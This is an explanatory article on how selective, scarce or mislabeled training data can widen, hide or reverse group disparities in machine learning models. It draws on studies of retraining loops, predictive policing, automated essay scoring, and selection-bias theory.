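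They tested the model on about 19,600 held-out human biographies, asking it to choose between each person's real profession and a related one. For each of the 28 professions, they compared the share of men it classified correctly with the share of women. They combined the differences into a root mean square, an average that gives large gaps extra weight and ignores which gender the model classified more accurately.

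| Training after the first round | Highest later gap (points) | Final gap (points) | Final overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 12.6 | 12.6 | 74.3% |
| Continued biographies, same model | 20.4 | 19.4 | 77.4% |
| Continued biographies, fresh start | 18.3 | 17.9 | 78.0% |
| Whole biographies, same model | 18.8 | 13.5 | 71.7% |
| Whole biographies, fresh start | 19.7 | 18.9 | 81.8% |

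All five versions began with an overall accuracy of 80.1% and a gap of 13.2 points between men and women. In the last row, overall accuracy rose while the gap widened by almost six points, so a developer watching only overall accuracy would have seen an improvement.

Some professions changed far more than the average. When the same model trained on continued biographies, its accuracy gap in favor of male attorneys over female attorneys grew from 20.5 points to 49. The only other option for an attorney was "paralegal", so the model labeled every female attorney it got wrong as a paralegal. For nurses, the gap favored women and grew from 9 points to 43, as the model mistook a larger share of male nurses than of female nurses for physicians.

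The results are too uneven to show steady, unlimited growth. The gap for physicians jumped to 44 points in the fourth round and was back at 12 in the fifth. In the version that trained the same model on whole biographies, the average gap rose and then returned almost to its starting point. By then that model scored 24.6% on MMLU, a four-option general knowledge test, which is no better than guessing. The gap may therefore have shrunk because the model got worse at everything.

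The study also used only one small model and one set of biographies. The mechanism differs from the schools' clear-outs because nobody selected records by outcome. Every round contained the same number of biographies per profession, so a change in how common each profession was can't explain the wider gaps. A more likely explanation is that the generated text linked gender and profession more strongly than the human text had. The study is good evidence that retraining can widen an accuracy gap, but it gives little indication of how much selection alone would widen one.

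### When a loop settles

Whether a loop keeps growing depends heavily on how much data reaches it from outside. Police learn of some crimes from residents' calls, which can come from either area wherever the officer goes. Ensign and colleagues derive the long-run split when the model mixes these reports with police discoveries. Applied to areas with crime rates of 10% and 11%, their formula gives these results:

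| Weight on police discoveries | Patrols sent to the 11% area in the long run |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 99% | 91% |
| 90% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 0% | 52% |

Even a small weight on independent reports prevents the extreme result, and an equal mix comes within about one percentage point of the correct split. For the two Oakland areas, which differ more, an equal mix gives about 60%, while the correct figure is 56.7%. The formula assumes that residents report crime at the true rate everywhere. Ensign and colleagues note considerable evidence that reporting is skewed by area and type of crime, and skewed reports would make the loop settle on the wrong split.

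The biography experiment fits this pattern, since the gap stayed between 11 and 13 points when the model trained repeatedly on human text. In the promotion simulations, Meldgin and colleagues found that the cumulative bias was smaller when more people left and when departures depended more strongly on good or poor performance.

A loop can also settle because it no longer receives the data that would correct it. If the two schools entered only the pupils the model predicted would pass the exam, School B would enter nobody after the fifth clear-out. The archive would then get no new results from School B, and the model would keep predicting failure for the school's pupils, 55% of whom would have passed. Applicants' decisions can have a similar effect. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes a "sampling feedback loop" in which a group's low admission rate in one round discourages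 its members from applying in the next.

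## The view that scarcity makes the learner magnify the disparity

When the office discarded files by exam result, the sample had the wrong mix of passes and failures. A sample can also have the right mix at each school but contain very few files from one of them. On the second view, this shortage matters most. The learning algorithm enlarges the imbalance in the sample, because getting a small group right does little to reduce the average error that the algorithm minimises.

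### How average error weights the groups

Training usually means searching for the model with the lowest average loss, where the loss is a number for how wrong a prediction is. Like overall accuracy, this average weights each school by its share of the files:

average loss = (A's share of files × A's average loss) + (B's share of files × B's average loss)

If School B supplies 2% of the files, cutting its average loss by 10 points lowers the average loss over all files by only 0.2 points, about as much as cutting School A's by 0.2 points. The same shares weight the gradient, which determines how each training step adjusts the model.

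The weights matter when one model can't suit both groups. Suppose the model is given each pupil's mock exam mark but not their school. At School A, pupils with a mock mark of 40 or more go on to pass the real exam, and they make up 60% of the school. School B marks its mocks more harshly, so pupils there go on to pass with a mock mark of 35 or more, and they make up 55% of the school. At each school, 5% of pupils have mock marks from 35 to 39.

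If School A supplies most of the files, whether 51% or 99%, the cut-off with the fewest mistakes is 40. The model is then right about everyone at School A but wrongly predicts failure for 5% of pupils at School B. Its predicted pass rates are 60% for School A and 50% for School B, so the outcome gap grows from 5 points to 10.

If School B supplied most of the files, the cut-off would fall to 35 and the mistakes would move to School A. The predicted pass rates would be 65% and 55%, still 10 points apart. In this example, each school's share of the data determines which has the lower accuracy, but the wider gap in predictions comes from using one cut-off for both. A model that was also given the school, and had enough files to find each cut-off, would make no mistakes at either.

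Even a model flexible enough to fit both groups may fit the larger one first. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) write the total loss as a majority part plus a minority part. They prove that if the minority part is small and smooth enough, each solution for the full data lies close to a solution for the majority alone. Training can therefore arrive near a majority-only solution and then move very slowly, because the remaining gradients are tiny.

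Their experiments include one on Adult, a set of US census records that researchers use to predict whether someone earns over $50,000. High-income women made up 3% of the training records. A neural network that had reached 90% accuracy overall needed 416% more training to reach 90% on those women. In another experiment, Bachoc and colleagues cut one of ten classes of photographs to 1% of its usual size, and seven networks needed between 145% and 450% more training to catch up on that class. A developer who stopped training once overall accuracy looked good would have stopped too early for the small class. But these figures measure accuracy on the training data, and high-income women are rare partly because high incomes are rare, so the delay isn't purely an effect of group size.

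### Scoring English learners' answers

In *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to software that scores eighth graders' short written answers on the California Science Test. Human raters give each answer 0, 1 or 2. Students still learning English wrote about 14% of the answers. On the median question, only 3.76% of their answers earned a 2, and these made up less than 1% of all answers.

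The software is therefore trained on hardly any excellent answers in the kind of English these students write. Wang and colleagues argue that it learns to recognize a 2 from fluent writers' answers and may treat fluent phrasing as knowledge of science. Even among answers with the same score, a simple classifier could partly distinguish the two groups' writing, achieving 0.79 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

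When a question has few answers, its test set might contain three or fewer top-scoring answers from English learners, too few to measure anything. Wang and colleagues instead took five questions with about 200,000 answers each and simulated a shortage by training on 1% of each question's training pool, or roughly 1,400 answers. Their counts imply that between 5 and 26 of these were top-scoring answers from English learners. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, ten times on each question and tested it on a large fixed set.

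Their measure compares two gaps. The human gap is the share of other students who got a 2 from the raters, minus the share of English learners who did. The predicted gap is the same difference in the model's scores.

amplification = predicted gap − human gap

To see which mistakes produce amplification, take one group at a time. Let FP be the share of its answers to which the model gives a 2 and the raters didn't, and FN the share to which the raters gave a 2 and the model didn't. (These are shares of all the group's answers, unlike the false-positive and false-negative rates for the two schools.) Answers that get a 2 from both count towards both rates, so they cancel:

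predicted rate − human rate = FP − FN

Subtracting the English learners' shift from the other students' shift gives the amplification:

amplification = (FP for others − FP for English learners) + (FN for English learners − FN for others)

The gap widens when the model overestimates other students, underestimates English learners, or both. In the mock-exam example with a cut-off of 40, the only mistakes are false negatives for 5% of School B's pupils, so the amplification is 5 points.

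Without any added training data, the model widened the gap on all five questions:

| Question | Overall accuracy | Amplification (points) | Standard deviation over ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.2% | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 94.3% | 1.32 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 91.3% | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 88.7% | 1.56 | 1.26 |
| 5 | 91.5% | 1.35 | 1.02 |

The average was 1.19 points, and the predicted gaps were between 3.4% and 9.0% wider than the human ones. The result was statistically significant on every question, so the direction is fairly secure, though the effect is small and varied a lot between runs. (Most of the paper concerns a remedy that uses synthetic answers.)

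The evidence for the proposed mechanism is weaker. If only 3.76% of English learners' answers deserve a 2, their FN can't exceed 3.76 points, even if the model misses every one. If 25% of other students' answers deserved a 2 and the model missed a tenth of them, those students' FN would be 2.5 points. The model would have to miss two-thirds of the English learners' top answers to match that. Much of the amplification could therefore come from generous scoring of other students. Wang and colleagues report the total without its parts, so their results don't show whether the model undervalued good answers by English learners.

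This measure also differs from an accuracy gap. If the model made false positives on 4% of other students' answers and false negatives on another 4%, and both figures were 8% for English learners, amplification would be zero even though the model was wrong about them twice as often.

### The same test with more data

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, had several of the same researchers and used answers from the same test, but they varied the amount of data. For each question they trained BERT on four sets of equal size: only English learners' answers, only other students' answers, the real mix, and an equal mix. They then compared the difference between the two groups' average scores, on the scale from 0 to 2, with the difference that human raters had produced. The median differences were:

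| English learners' answers per question | Human raters | Real mix | Equal mix | Only other students | Only English learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 30,000 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| About 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| About 200 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.14 |

No model trained on 30,000 or 1,000 answers differed significantly from the human raters. The 1,000-answer result is weak because it covers only five questions, and with so few the significance test can't produce a p-value below 0.06. Two models trained on 200 answers differed significantly, but both narrowed the gap, probably because they had learned too little to tell good answers from bad. The model trained on 200 English learners' answers had a median accuracy of 54%, and a model that gives nearly everyone the same score shows hardly any gap.

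Even a model that had seen no English learners' answers did not significantly widen the difference in average scores, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the scarcity view. This suggests that extreme scarcity can reduce a disparity as well as magnify it. The result doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, who looked at top scores and found an effect of about one percentage point. A comparison of medians over a few questions could easily miss an effect that small.

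### One shared model or two separate ones

In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024), Subramonian, Bell and colleagues ask how much of a disparity comes from training on two groups together. In their mathematical model, each person's outcome is a weighted sum of features plus random noise. The groups can differ in their weights, the spread of their features and the amount of noise in their outcomes. The learning algorithm is ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum while penalizing large weights. To imitate neural networks of different sizes, the researchers first combine the features at random into a chosen number of new ones, and that number is the trained model's parameter count.

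They define a group's risk as the average squared difference between the model's predictions and the group's true rule. They then compare the difference in risk under one shared model with the difference when each group has its own:

ratio = |risk for group 2 − risk for group 1|, shared model / |risk for group 2 − risk for group 1|, separate models

If the separate models have risks of 0.2 and 0.3 and the shared model has risks of 0.2 and 0.45, the ratio is 0.25/0.10, or 2.5. Any ratio above 1 counts as amplification. Because risk is a squared error, the ratio measures a disparity in the size of errors, which is related to an accuracy gap but not the same as one.

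In this theory, a shared model can amplify a disparity even when each group supplies exactly half the data. The model has to fit both groups' rules and noise, and it may still have too few records relative to the number of features.

The effect of model size is irregular. A model with about as many parameters as records has just enough parameters to fit every record exactly, including the noise, and its errors on new people tend to peak at that size. The shared model reaches this point when its parameters match the total number of records, but separate models, each trained on half the records, reach it at half that size. When there are more features than records, the ratio therefore drops below 1 at the smaller size, where the separate models do badly, and peaks above 1 at the larger size. For even bigger models, it levels off above 1, and this plateau is highest when there are about as many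 features as records.

A strong penalty, or a short training time, keeps the ratio close to 1. What happens as the penalty weakens or training continues depends on the size of the model. Subramonian and colleagues report this general pattern for balanced groups with equal noise and three features for every four records:

| Model size | Strong penalty or short training | Weak penalty or long training |
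|---|---|---|
| Fewer parameters than records | About 1 | Below 1 |
| About as many | About 1 | Below 1, then above 1 |
| More parameters than records | About 1 | Above 1 |

For training time, they use an approximation that treats training for a time *t* as equivalent to a penalty of 1/*t*.

For large models, this seems to conflict with Bachoc and colleagues' advice to train longer to help the minority. But they timed how long a network took to fit the minority's training records, whereas Subramonian and colleagues calculated errors on new people. A large network can eventually memorise a few records from a small group and still predict badly for the rest of that group. Longer training is therefore worth trying, but only testing on new records from each group can show whether it helped.

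The ratio can also be large simply because the separate models' disparity is small. In one special case, with balanced groups and no penalty, the ratio approaches *c*/|*c* − 1|, where *c* is the variance of group 2's noise divided by that of group 1's. The ratio is 2 when *c* is 2 and 11 when *c* is 1.1, and it grows without limit as the noise levels become equal. As *c* goes from 2 to 1.1, the shared model's disparity, which is proportional to *c*, falls by 45%, while the separate models' disparity, which is proportional to |*c* − 1|, falls by 90%.

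A shared model can also reduce a disparity. Subramonian and colleagues trained a neural network on equal numbers of red and green digit images, after mislabelling 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. When they trained a separate network for each colour, the errors on the two colours differed considerably. The shared network's errors differed much less, because it could learn from the cleaner red labels and apply the same rule to green digits. In their mathematical model, the researchers instead gave one group 90% of the data and gave the smaller group some features that did not vary in the larger one. The smaller group could then have higher errors however large the model was.

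The theory assumes roughly bell-shaped data and a model that is linear in its features, so its exact thresholds may not carry over to modern networks. Its main lesson for the scarcity view is that the groups' shares of the data don't alone determine how much the model magnifies the disparity.

### When borrowing from the larger group helps

Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2022), in *Bias-inducing geometries*, reach a similar conclusion for classification, where they can compare accuracy directly. Their model represents two groups as overlapping clouds of points. Each group has its own linear rule for assigning labels, and a single linear classifier learns from the combined data. They can vary the groups' shares, the spread of each cloud, the similarity of the two rules and the number of records per feature, and calculate the resulting accuracy exactly for very large problems.

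A single classifier can't be fully accurate for both groups if their rules differ, as in the mock-exam example. But Sarao Mannelli and colleagues find that it can be less accurate for the smaller group even when one rule fits everyone perfectly. This happens when group membership correlates with the outcome, and the accuracy gap widens as records become scarcer. If the groups are alike in every other respect, the gap disappears when each supplies half the data.

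If one group's points are more spread out, however, equal sample sizes leave a gap in accuracy, because the more varied group needs more examples. A group with only 10% of the data can even have the higher accuracy if its points lie close together.

Relying on the larger group's patterns can also help the smaller group. When the two rules are similar enough, so that features mean roughly the same thing in both groups, the smaller group gets better predictions from the shared classifier than from one trained on its own few records. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues call this positive transfer. With a moderate amount of data, even the larger group gains. If School B marked its mocks only one point more harshly than School A, the shared cut-off would be far better than one guessed from five of School B's files.

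### Cautious estimates and rare outcomes

O'Neill and Costello (2023), in *Systematic Bias in Sample Inference and its Effect on Machine Learning*, offer a different explanation, which doesn't involve competition between groups. They start from the rule of succession. If *K* out of *N* similar people had an outcome, and nothing else is known, the rule estimates its probability as (*K* + 1)/(*N* + 2) instead of *K*/*N*. In their example, everyone with a certain combination of features has the outcome: 16 out of 16 people in the larger group and 4 out of 4 in the smaller. The rule gives 17/18, or 0.94, for the larger group and 5/6, or 0.83, for the smaller. The smaller group's estimate is lower only because it has fewer records.

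O'Neill and Costello argue that this happens even in large datasets, because a model in effect bases its estimate for each new person on a small set of similar records. But the rule moves estimates towards one-half without crossing it, since (*K* + 1)/(*N* + 2) is above one-half exactly when *K* is more than half of *N*. A model that predicts the more likely outcome would therefore make the same predictions with or without the rule. But a lender that used the rule and approved only people with at least a 90% estimated chance of repaying would accept the larger group in the example and reject the smaller.

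They also describe an effect of the 50% cut-off itself. Suppose 20% of people have an outcome and the features don't help predict who they are. In a random set of five records, the outcome is in the majority only 5.8% of the time, so a model that follows the majority predicts it for about 6% of people instead of 20%. The outcome's rarity causes this underprediction, not a shortage of records, and bigger sets make it worse. The effect reverses for outcomes more common than 50%, which is why the original two-school model predicted a pass for everyone.

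Their evidence supports the cut-off effect better than the small-sample effect. They examined a decision tree's predictions for more than 70 subsets of Adult and of COMPAS, a set of records about US criminal defendants. A score combining the outcome rate with the frequency of small sets correlated with underprediction at 0.56 in Adult and 0.85 in COMPAS. The outcome rate alone correlated at 0.50 and 0.86, so information about small sets added little in Adult and nothing in COMPAS.

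Adult also shows that the choice of measure can determine whether a disparity appears to grow or shrink. In O'Neill and Costello's figures, 30% of men and 12% of women had high incomes, while a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) predicted 25% and 9%. The proportional drop was larger for women, at 25% against 17% for men. But the gap between men and women narrowed from 18 percentage points to 16, which would be a reduction under Wang and colleagues' measure.

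### The part that more records can reduce

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, provide a way to separate a shortage of records from other causes. They split a group's expected error into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that even the best possible rule would make with the available features. Bias is used here as a statistical term for the error from a model too inflexible to represent that rule. Variance is the error that arises because a different random sample would have produced a different model. For classification, the formula weights the noise and variance terms, since an unstable model is sometimes right by luck. The difference in error between two groups is the sum of the differences in the three parts. More records of the same kind reduce variance, a more flexible model can reduce bias, and only better features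 reduce noise.

In the original example, where the school is the model's only input, the gap of 5 points is all noise. Suppose the sample contains many files from School A but only a few from School B, drawn at random from many years of records in which the pass rate was always 55%. By chance, most of those few may be failures, and then the model predicts "fail" for the whole school.

| Files from School B | Chance that most are failures | Average accuracy at School B | Average accuracy gap (points) |
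|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 32% | 51.8% | 8.2 |
| 101 | 16% | 53.4% | 6.6 |
| 501 | 1% | 54.9% | 5.1 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 55.0% | 5.0 |

With 21 files, any one model has a gap of either 5 or 15 points, and the average gap is 8.2 points. Scarcity accounts for the 3.2 points above the original 5-point gap, so adding files can remove only those 3.2 points.

To estimate the removable part in real data, Chen and colleagues train models on samples of increasing size and fit a curve to each group's error:

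error with *n* records = *αn*^(−*β*) + *δ*

The first term shrinks as *n* grows, leaving *δ*. For a random forest on Adult, the difference between men's and women's false-negative rates fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. With unlimited data, the estimated difference would be about 4 percentage points. The estimated difference in false-positive rates would be about 8 points, almost the same as with the existing training set, so more records would not reduce it.

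The Adult results also count against the idea that the smaller group always fares worse. Women make up about a third of the records and had a higher false-negative rate than men (45% against 39%), but the forest had a higher overall error rate for men, whose incomes were harder to predict from the available features. Results were also mixed when Chen and colleagues used hospital records to predict deaths in intensive care. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, although they made up only 3.4% of the sample, compared with 71% for white patients.

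Some disparities appear to come from a shortage of data. In a model that predicted book ratings from the text of reviews, the mean squared error was 0.36 for female authors and 0.22 for male authors. Chen and colleagues' curves suggested that more reviews of books by the less represented gender might eliminate the difference. Splitting the data by group made the shortage worse. When they tried separate classifiers for each group in preliminary tests, error rates rose for both, as expected if each group's data helps the model learn about the other (positive transfer).

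Other disparities need new features. Among managers and executives in Adult, the forest missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the available features explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, finer job categories might help more than extra rows.

These curves assume that new records come from the same distribution as the people the model will be used on. With the earlier selection factor of 1.3, adding files lowers the model's average accuracy at School B from 49.4% with 21 files to 45% with an unlimited number.

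## The view that sampling can hide or reverse the disparity

Some earlier results went against the idea that a worse sample means a larger gap. When the office's selection factor rose above 1.5, the accuracy gap between the two schools reversed. When Guo and colleagues trained answer-scoring models on only 200 answers, the models narrowed the difference between groups. On the third view, a poor sample can distort a disparity in either direction, so these cases are not exceptions.

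Suppose School A enters every pupil for the exam, but School B is 1.3 times as likely to enter a pupil who would pass as one who would fail. By the odds rule, the odds of passing in School B's records rise from 1.22 to 1.59, a pass rate of 61.4%. School A's rate stays at 60%, so School B appears stronger. The model still predicts "pass" for everyone, which is right for 60% of all pupils at School A and 55% at School B, but a test on the records would show higher accuracy at School B.

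### Small and lopsided samples

Zhioua, Binkyte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origins of Sampling Bias*, examine two faults that other researchers often group under one name. Sample size bias comes from a training set that has the right mix of groups but is small. Underrepresentation bias comes from a training set with the wrong mix. They define each as a difference between two gaps:

sample size bias = gap after training on *m* records − gap after training on the largest set available

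underrepresentation bias = gap with the chosen mix of groups − gap with the population's mix

The gap can be a difference in overall error or in a rate such as the true-positive rate, which is the share of people with the outcome for whom the model predicts it. If the gap starts out positive, a negative bias means the poor sample has shrunk it.

Zhioua and colleagues used three benchmark data sets (Adult, COMPAS and a Dutch census) and five common classifiers, including logistic regression and random forests. They studied the effect of sample size by training models on progressively larger sets, from 10 to 2,000 records for COMPAS. They then studied the effect of group mix by keeping the training set at 1,000 records and varying each group's share, down to a fraction of 1%. For each setting, they drew 30 samples, trained a model on each and averaged the gaps. They tested the models on sets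 the size of the whole population.

They then altered the data to make the starting disparity larger or smaller. In one version of Adult, 90% of men and 10% of women had a high income, the positive outcome. In the most equal versions, the rate was 50% for both groups.

| Outcome rates of the two groups | Effect of a small sample | Effect of a very lopsided sample |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | Smaller gap, by up to 0.38 | Smaller gap on most measures |
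| 50% and 50% | Almost none | Larger gap |

A bias of 0.38 means that a small sample reduced the gap by 38 percentage points. The effect of a lopsided sample did not depend on which group was scarce. With rates of 90% and 10%, the gap was usually largest when the groups supplied similar numbers of records.

They attribute the small-sample result to the model learning less about the sensitive attribute, in this case sex. They measured how much each feature contributed to the predictions and found that sex contributed little after training on a few records and more as the training set grew. If the model hasn't learned that women in the data rarely have high incomes, a high-earning woman's sex can't lead it to misclassify her as a low earner.

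Zhioua and colleagues describe the smaller gap as an underestimate of the true one, but their tests on large sets show that the models trained on few records did treat men and women more alike. The disparity in the population stays hidden, and it will show up in the predictions if the developer retrains the model on more data.

### What a smaller gap can conceal

A gap can shrink on one measure while it grows on another. Suppose 90% of pupils pass at School A and 10% at School B. A model trained on complete records predicts "pass" for everyone at School A and "fail" for everyone at School B. Its true-positive rates are 100% and 0%, but its accuracy is 90% at both schools. If School B's records go missing, a model trained only on School A's records predicts "pass" for everyone at both schools. The gap in true-positive rates disappears, but accuracy falls to 10% at School B and stays at 90%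 at School A.

Real data have other features, so the change is seldom this stark. In Zhioua and colleagues' experiments, gaps in overall error were less sensitive to the sample than gaps in true-positive or false-positive rates, so they recommend measures that, like overall error, combine false positives and false negatives. The largest reductions in disparity they found were therefore not in the accuracy gap.

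The averages need similar caution, because a gap of 10 points against one group cancels a gap of 10 points against the other. Suppose both schools had a pass rate of 55% and the model trained on 21 files from each. As in the earlier example, the model would have a 32% chance of predicting "fail" for each school, which would cut its accuracy there from 55% to 45%. The average accuracy gap over many samples would be zero, but a developer who trained only one model would have about a 44% chance of getting one that was 10 points less accurate for one school than for the other.

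The direction of the bias can change with sample size. In *Shedding Light on Underrepresentation and Sampling Bias in Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the work, Zhioua and Binkytė (2023) predicted the first-year grades of US law students and compared the squared errors for men and women. With fewer than 20 training records, the sample size bias favoured women instead of men, a switch they traced to variance.

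These experiments give little reason to expect that a poor sample will hide a disparity that starts small. With pass rates of 60% and 55%, there is only a 5-point difference to hide, and both chance and extreme underrepresentation can increase it. This is consistent with the earlier example, in which having only 21 files from School B widened the average accuracy gap.

### Leaving a group out altogether

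Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, ran a more direct test on data whose disparities they had not altered. They used seven data sets and made eight comparisons between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. They removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's records from training but kept that group in the test set. The models did not receive group membership as a feature. This table gives the difference in true-positive rates, averaged over ten runs, with the data sets in order of their original outcome gaps:

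| Data set and groups | Outcome gap (points) | Gap with all records (points) | Gap with the group left out (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime, ethnicity | 55 | 33 | 28 |
| Adult, marital status | 38 | 36 | 29* |
| Adult, gender | 20 | 8 | 21* |
| German credit, age | 15 | 7 | 6 |
| COMPAS, ethnicity | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Employment, ethnicity | 6 | 5 | 5 |
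| Chest X-rays, gender | 1 | 1 | 6* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. Leaving out the whole group significantly widened the gap in two comparisons and narrowed it in one. Removing 80% of its records made no significant difference in any of the eight comparisons. The gap shrank after the removal in the two comparisons with the largest outcome gaps, as Zhioua and colleagues' results would suggest, but three significant changes are too few to establish a rule.

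These results are awkward for the scarcity view too. One likely reason that so little changed is positive transfer from the advantaged group's records.

Faulty labels did far more damage. When Ceccon and colleagues changed the labels of a fifth of the high-earning women in Adult to "low income", the gap rose from 8 points to 21, as much as when they removed every woman. When a fifth of the disadvantaged group's positive labels were wrong, training without that group gave a smaller gap than training with it in six of the eight comparisons, though most of the differences were small relative to the variation between runs. Leaving out a group's records can therefore reduce the disparity if some of those records are mislabeled.

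### A group held to a higher bar

In the examples so far, disparities were hidden because the model learned too little from the samples, but prejudiced selection can also hide a disparity by making the lower-scoring group look better than it is. Suppose a college admits pupils from both schools and records how well they do. Ability follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 at each school, and the average is 0 at School A and −0.1 at School B. The college judges ability perfectly, but it admits pupils from School A if their ability is above 0 and pupils from School B only if theirs is at least 0.5.

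The average ability of the pupils above a bar is

average = *m* + *φ*(*z*) / [1 − *Φ*(*z*)]

where *m* is the school's average, *z* is the bar minus *m*, *φ* is the height of the standard bell curve and *Φ* is the share of the curve below a point. For School A, *z* is 0 and the formula gives 0.399/0.5, or 0.80. For School B, *z* is 0.6 and it gives −0.1 + 0.333/0.274, or 1.12. A model that learns from admitted pupils and uses only the school will therefore prefer every applicant from School B, although School B's pupils are slightly weaker on average.

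| Bar for School B | Share of School B admitted | Average ability of those admitted | Difference from School A's 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 65.5% | 0.46 | −0.34 |
| 0 | 46.0% | 0.76 | −0.04 |
| 0.5 | 27.4% | 1.12 | +0.32 |
| 1.0 | 13.6% | 1.51 | +0.71 |

The order switches once School B's bar is above about 0.05. The top row shows the opposite policy, a lower bar for School B. This more than triples the original difference of 0.1 and makes the model harsher on the school the college favoured.

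The higher bar reverses the disparity in predictions, so that the model favours School B, but it also creates a gap in accuracy, with larger errors for School B. The model overrates School A's applicants by 0.80 on average and School B's by 1.22. Its mean squared error over all applicants is 1.64 for School A and 2.48 for School B, whereas a model trained on every applicant would have an error of 1 for both.

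### The general result

Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, prove that this pattern holds more widely, and call it bias reversal. Their main example is police searches. An officer sees what will go into the record of a stop, such as the person's age and location, and also things that won't, such as how the person behaves. The officer searches anyone whose chance of carrying contraband is above a threshold. A prejudiced officer applies a lower threshold to Black people. If a model then learns from the people searched, its estimate for a person has two parts:

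predicted risk = true risk given the record + average extra risk that officers saw in the people they searched

Officers chose people who looked suspicious in ways the record leaves out, and the extra risk among those people inflates the model's estimates. But as officers become more prejudiced, they search Black people on weaker grounds, so the extra risk among the Black people they search falls, and so does the model's estimate. If officers searched every Black person, the extra risk would be zero. The estimates for white people don't change. A search rule based on the model would therefore pick fewer Black people the more prejudiced the officers had been.

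The proof shows the direction of change as prejudice grows, not that the model ends up favouring the group. Similarly, a bar of 0.03 for School B would shrink the disparity without reversing it. Rambachan and Roth also distinguish favourable treatment from accuracy. In the hiring version of their model, where prejudice means a higher bar, the overestimate for the group grows as the algorithm treats the group more favourably.

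The result requires the decision-maker to have useful information that the model lacks. For example, applicants from both schools might have a predicted ability of 0.5 based on their files, with an interview revealing the rest. If the part revealed has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the bar is 0 at School A and 0.5 at School B, the admitted applicants average 0.64 at School A and 0.90 at School B. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the averages are 0.50 and 0.58. If the interview adds nothing, School B's advantage disappears.

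Rambachan and Roth also assume that the outcome is recorded without bias, that the model has plenty of data and that prejudice takes the form of a different threshold for one group. Stereotypes, or less reliable judgements about one group, might have other effects. The result still holds if officers make random errors of judgement, under a fairly mild condition on how those errors are distributed, but it may fail if race is removed from the model. It holds if race can be fully inferred from the other features, but if race can be only partly inferred, more prejudice can raise or lower the average predictions.

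### When the label is the decision

The college could instead train a model on everyone who applied, using its past decisions as labels, to predict which applicants it would admit. With a bar of 0 for both schools, the model would learn admission rates of 50% and 46%. With the higher bar for School B, it would learn 50% and 27%. The prejudice that made School B's admitted pupils look stronger would therefore widen the gap in admission rates from 4 points to 23.

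Rambachan and Roth prove that this switch is general, and that it also happens when developers fill in missing outcomes as "no":

| What the model predicts | Whose records it uses | Effect of more prejudice against a group |
|---|---|---|
| The later outcome | People selected | More favourable predictions |
| The past decision | Everyone | Less favourable predictions |
| The outcome, with "no" for anyone not selected | Everyone | Less favourable predictions |

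In the table, "selected" means hired or admitted. For police searches, the last row means recording people who weren't searched as carrying nothing. If police search one group more often, they find more of its contraband, so the group looks riskier.

The same problem is common in medicine. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study what happens when records count untested patients as healthy and doctors test some groups less than others. They warn that a model trained on such labels could amplify the bias in them. For example, if 10% of each of two groups are ill but doctors test 80% of the ill patients in one group and 60% in the other, the records will show illness rates of 8% and 6%, and a model will learn that the less-tested group is healthier.

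Rambachan and Roth checked all three rows of the table with New York's stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2013, using only stops in which police had searched someone, so that every outcome was known. They treated the officers' stated reasons for the stop as the information hidden from the model. To simulate officers who made only half of these searches, they deleted the results for people whose estimated risk was below a threshold, and they lowered the threshold for Black people step by step. As it fell, the model of contraband placed fewer Black people in the riskier half, while the other two models placed more there. This confirms that the effect can appear in a finite data set, but it is weaker evidence about real policing because the simulated officers followed the threshold rule that the theory assumes.

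### Whether decision-makers knew more than the records

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, test the assumption about hidden information. They studied how a Fortune 500 company chose applicants to interview for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company assigned applicants to résumé screeners at random, and some screeners were stricter than others. If the screeners had been using helpful information that the data lacked, the applicants picked by strict screeners should have done better later than those picked by lenient ones, but they did not.

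There was therefore little scope for bias reversal at this company. Li and colleagues trained a standard model to predict whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed, and estimated that 32% of its picks would be hired, compared with 10% of the screeners' picks. But Black and Hispanic applicants made up only 4.2% of the model's picks, compared with 9.4% of the screeners'. This doesn't directly refute bias reversal, which is a claim about models trained on more and less prejudiced decisions, because the study compared a model with human screeners. The label also depends on whom the company chose to hire after the interviews, so the model would tend to inherit any prejudice in those choices.

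New York's bail courts come closer to meeting the conditions for reversal, because judges meet defendants at a short hearing and may learn things that aren't in the file. If judges released Black defendants at a lower rate because they held them to a stricter standard, the Black defendants they released should have been safer than expected from their files, and a model trained on released defendants should have been lenient towards Black defendants. But the conventional model that Arnold and colleagues examined was harsher on them. If reversal occurred, it was too weak to offset the effect of features such as previous convictions.

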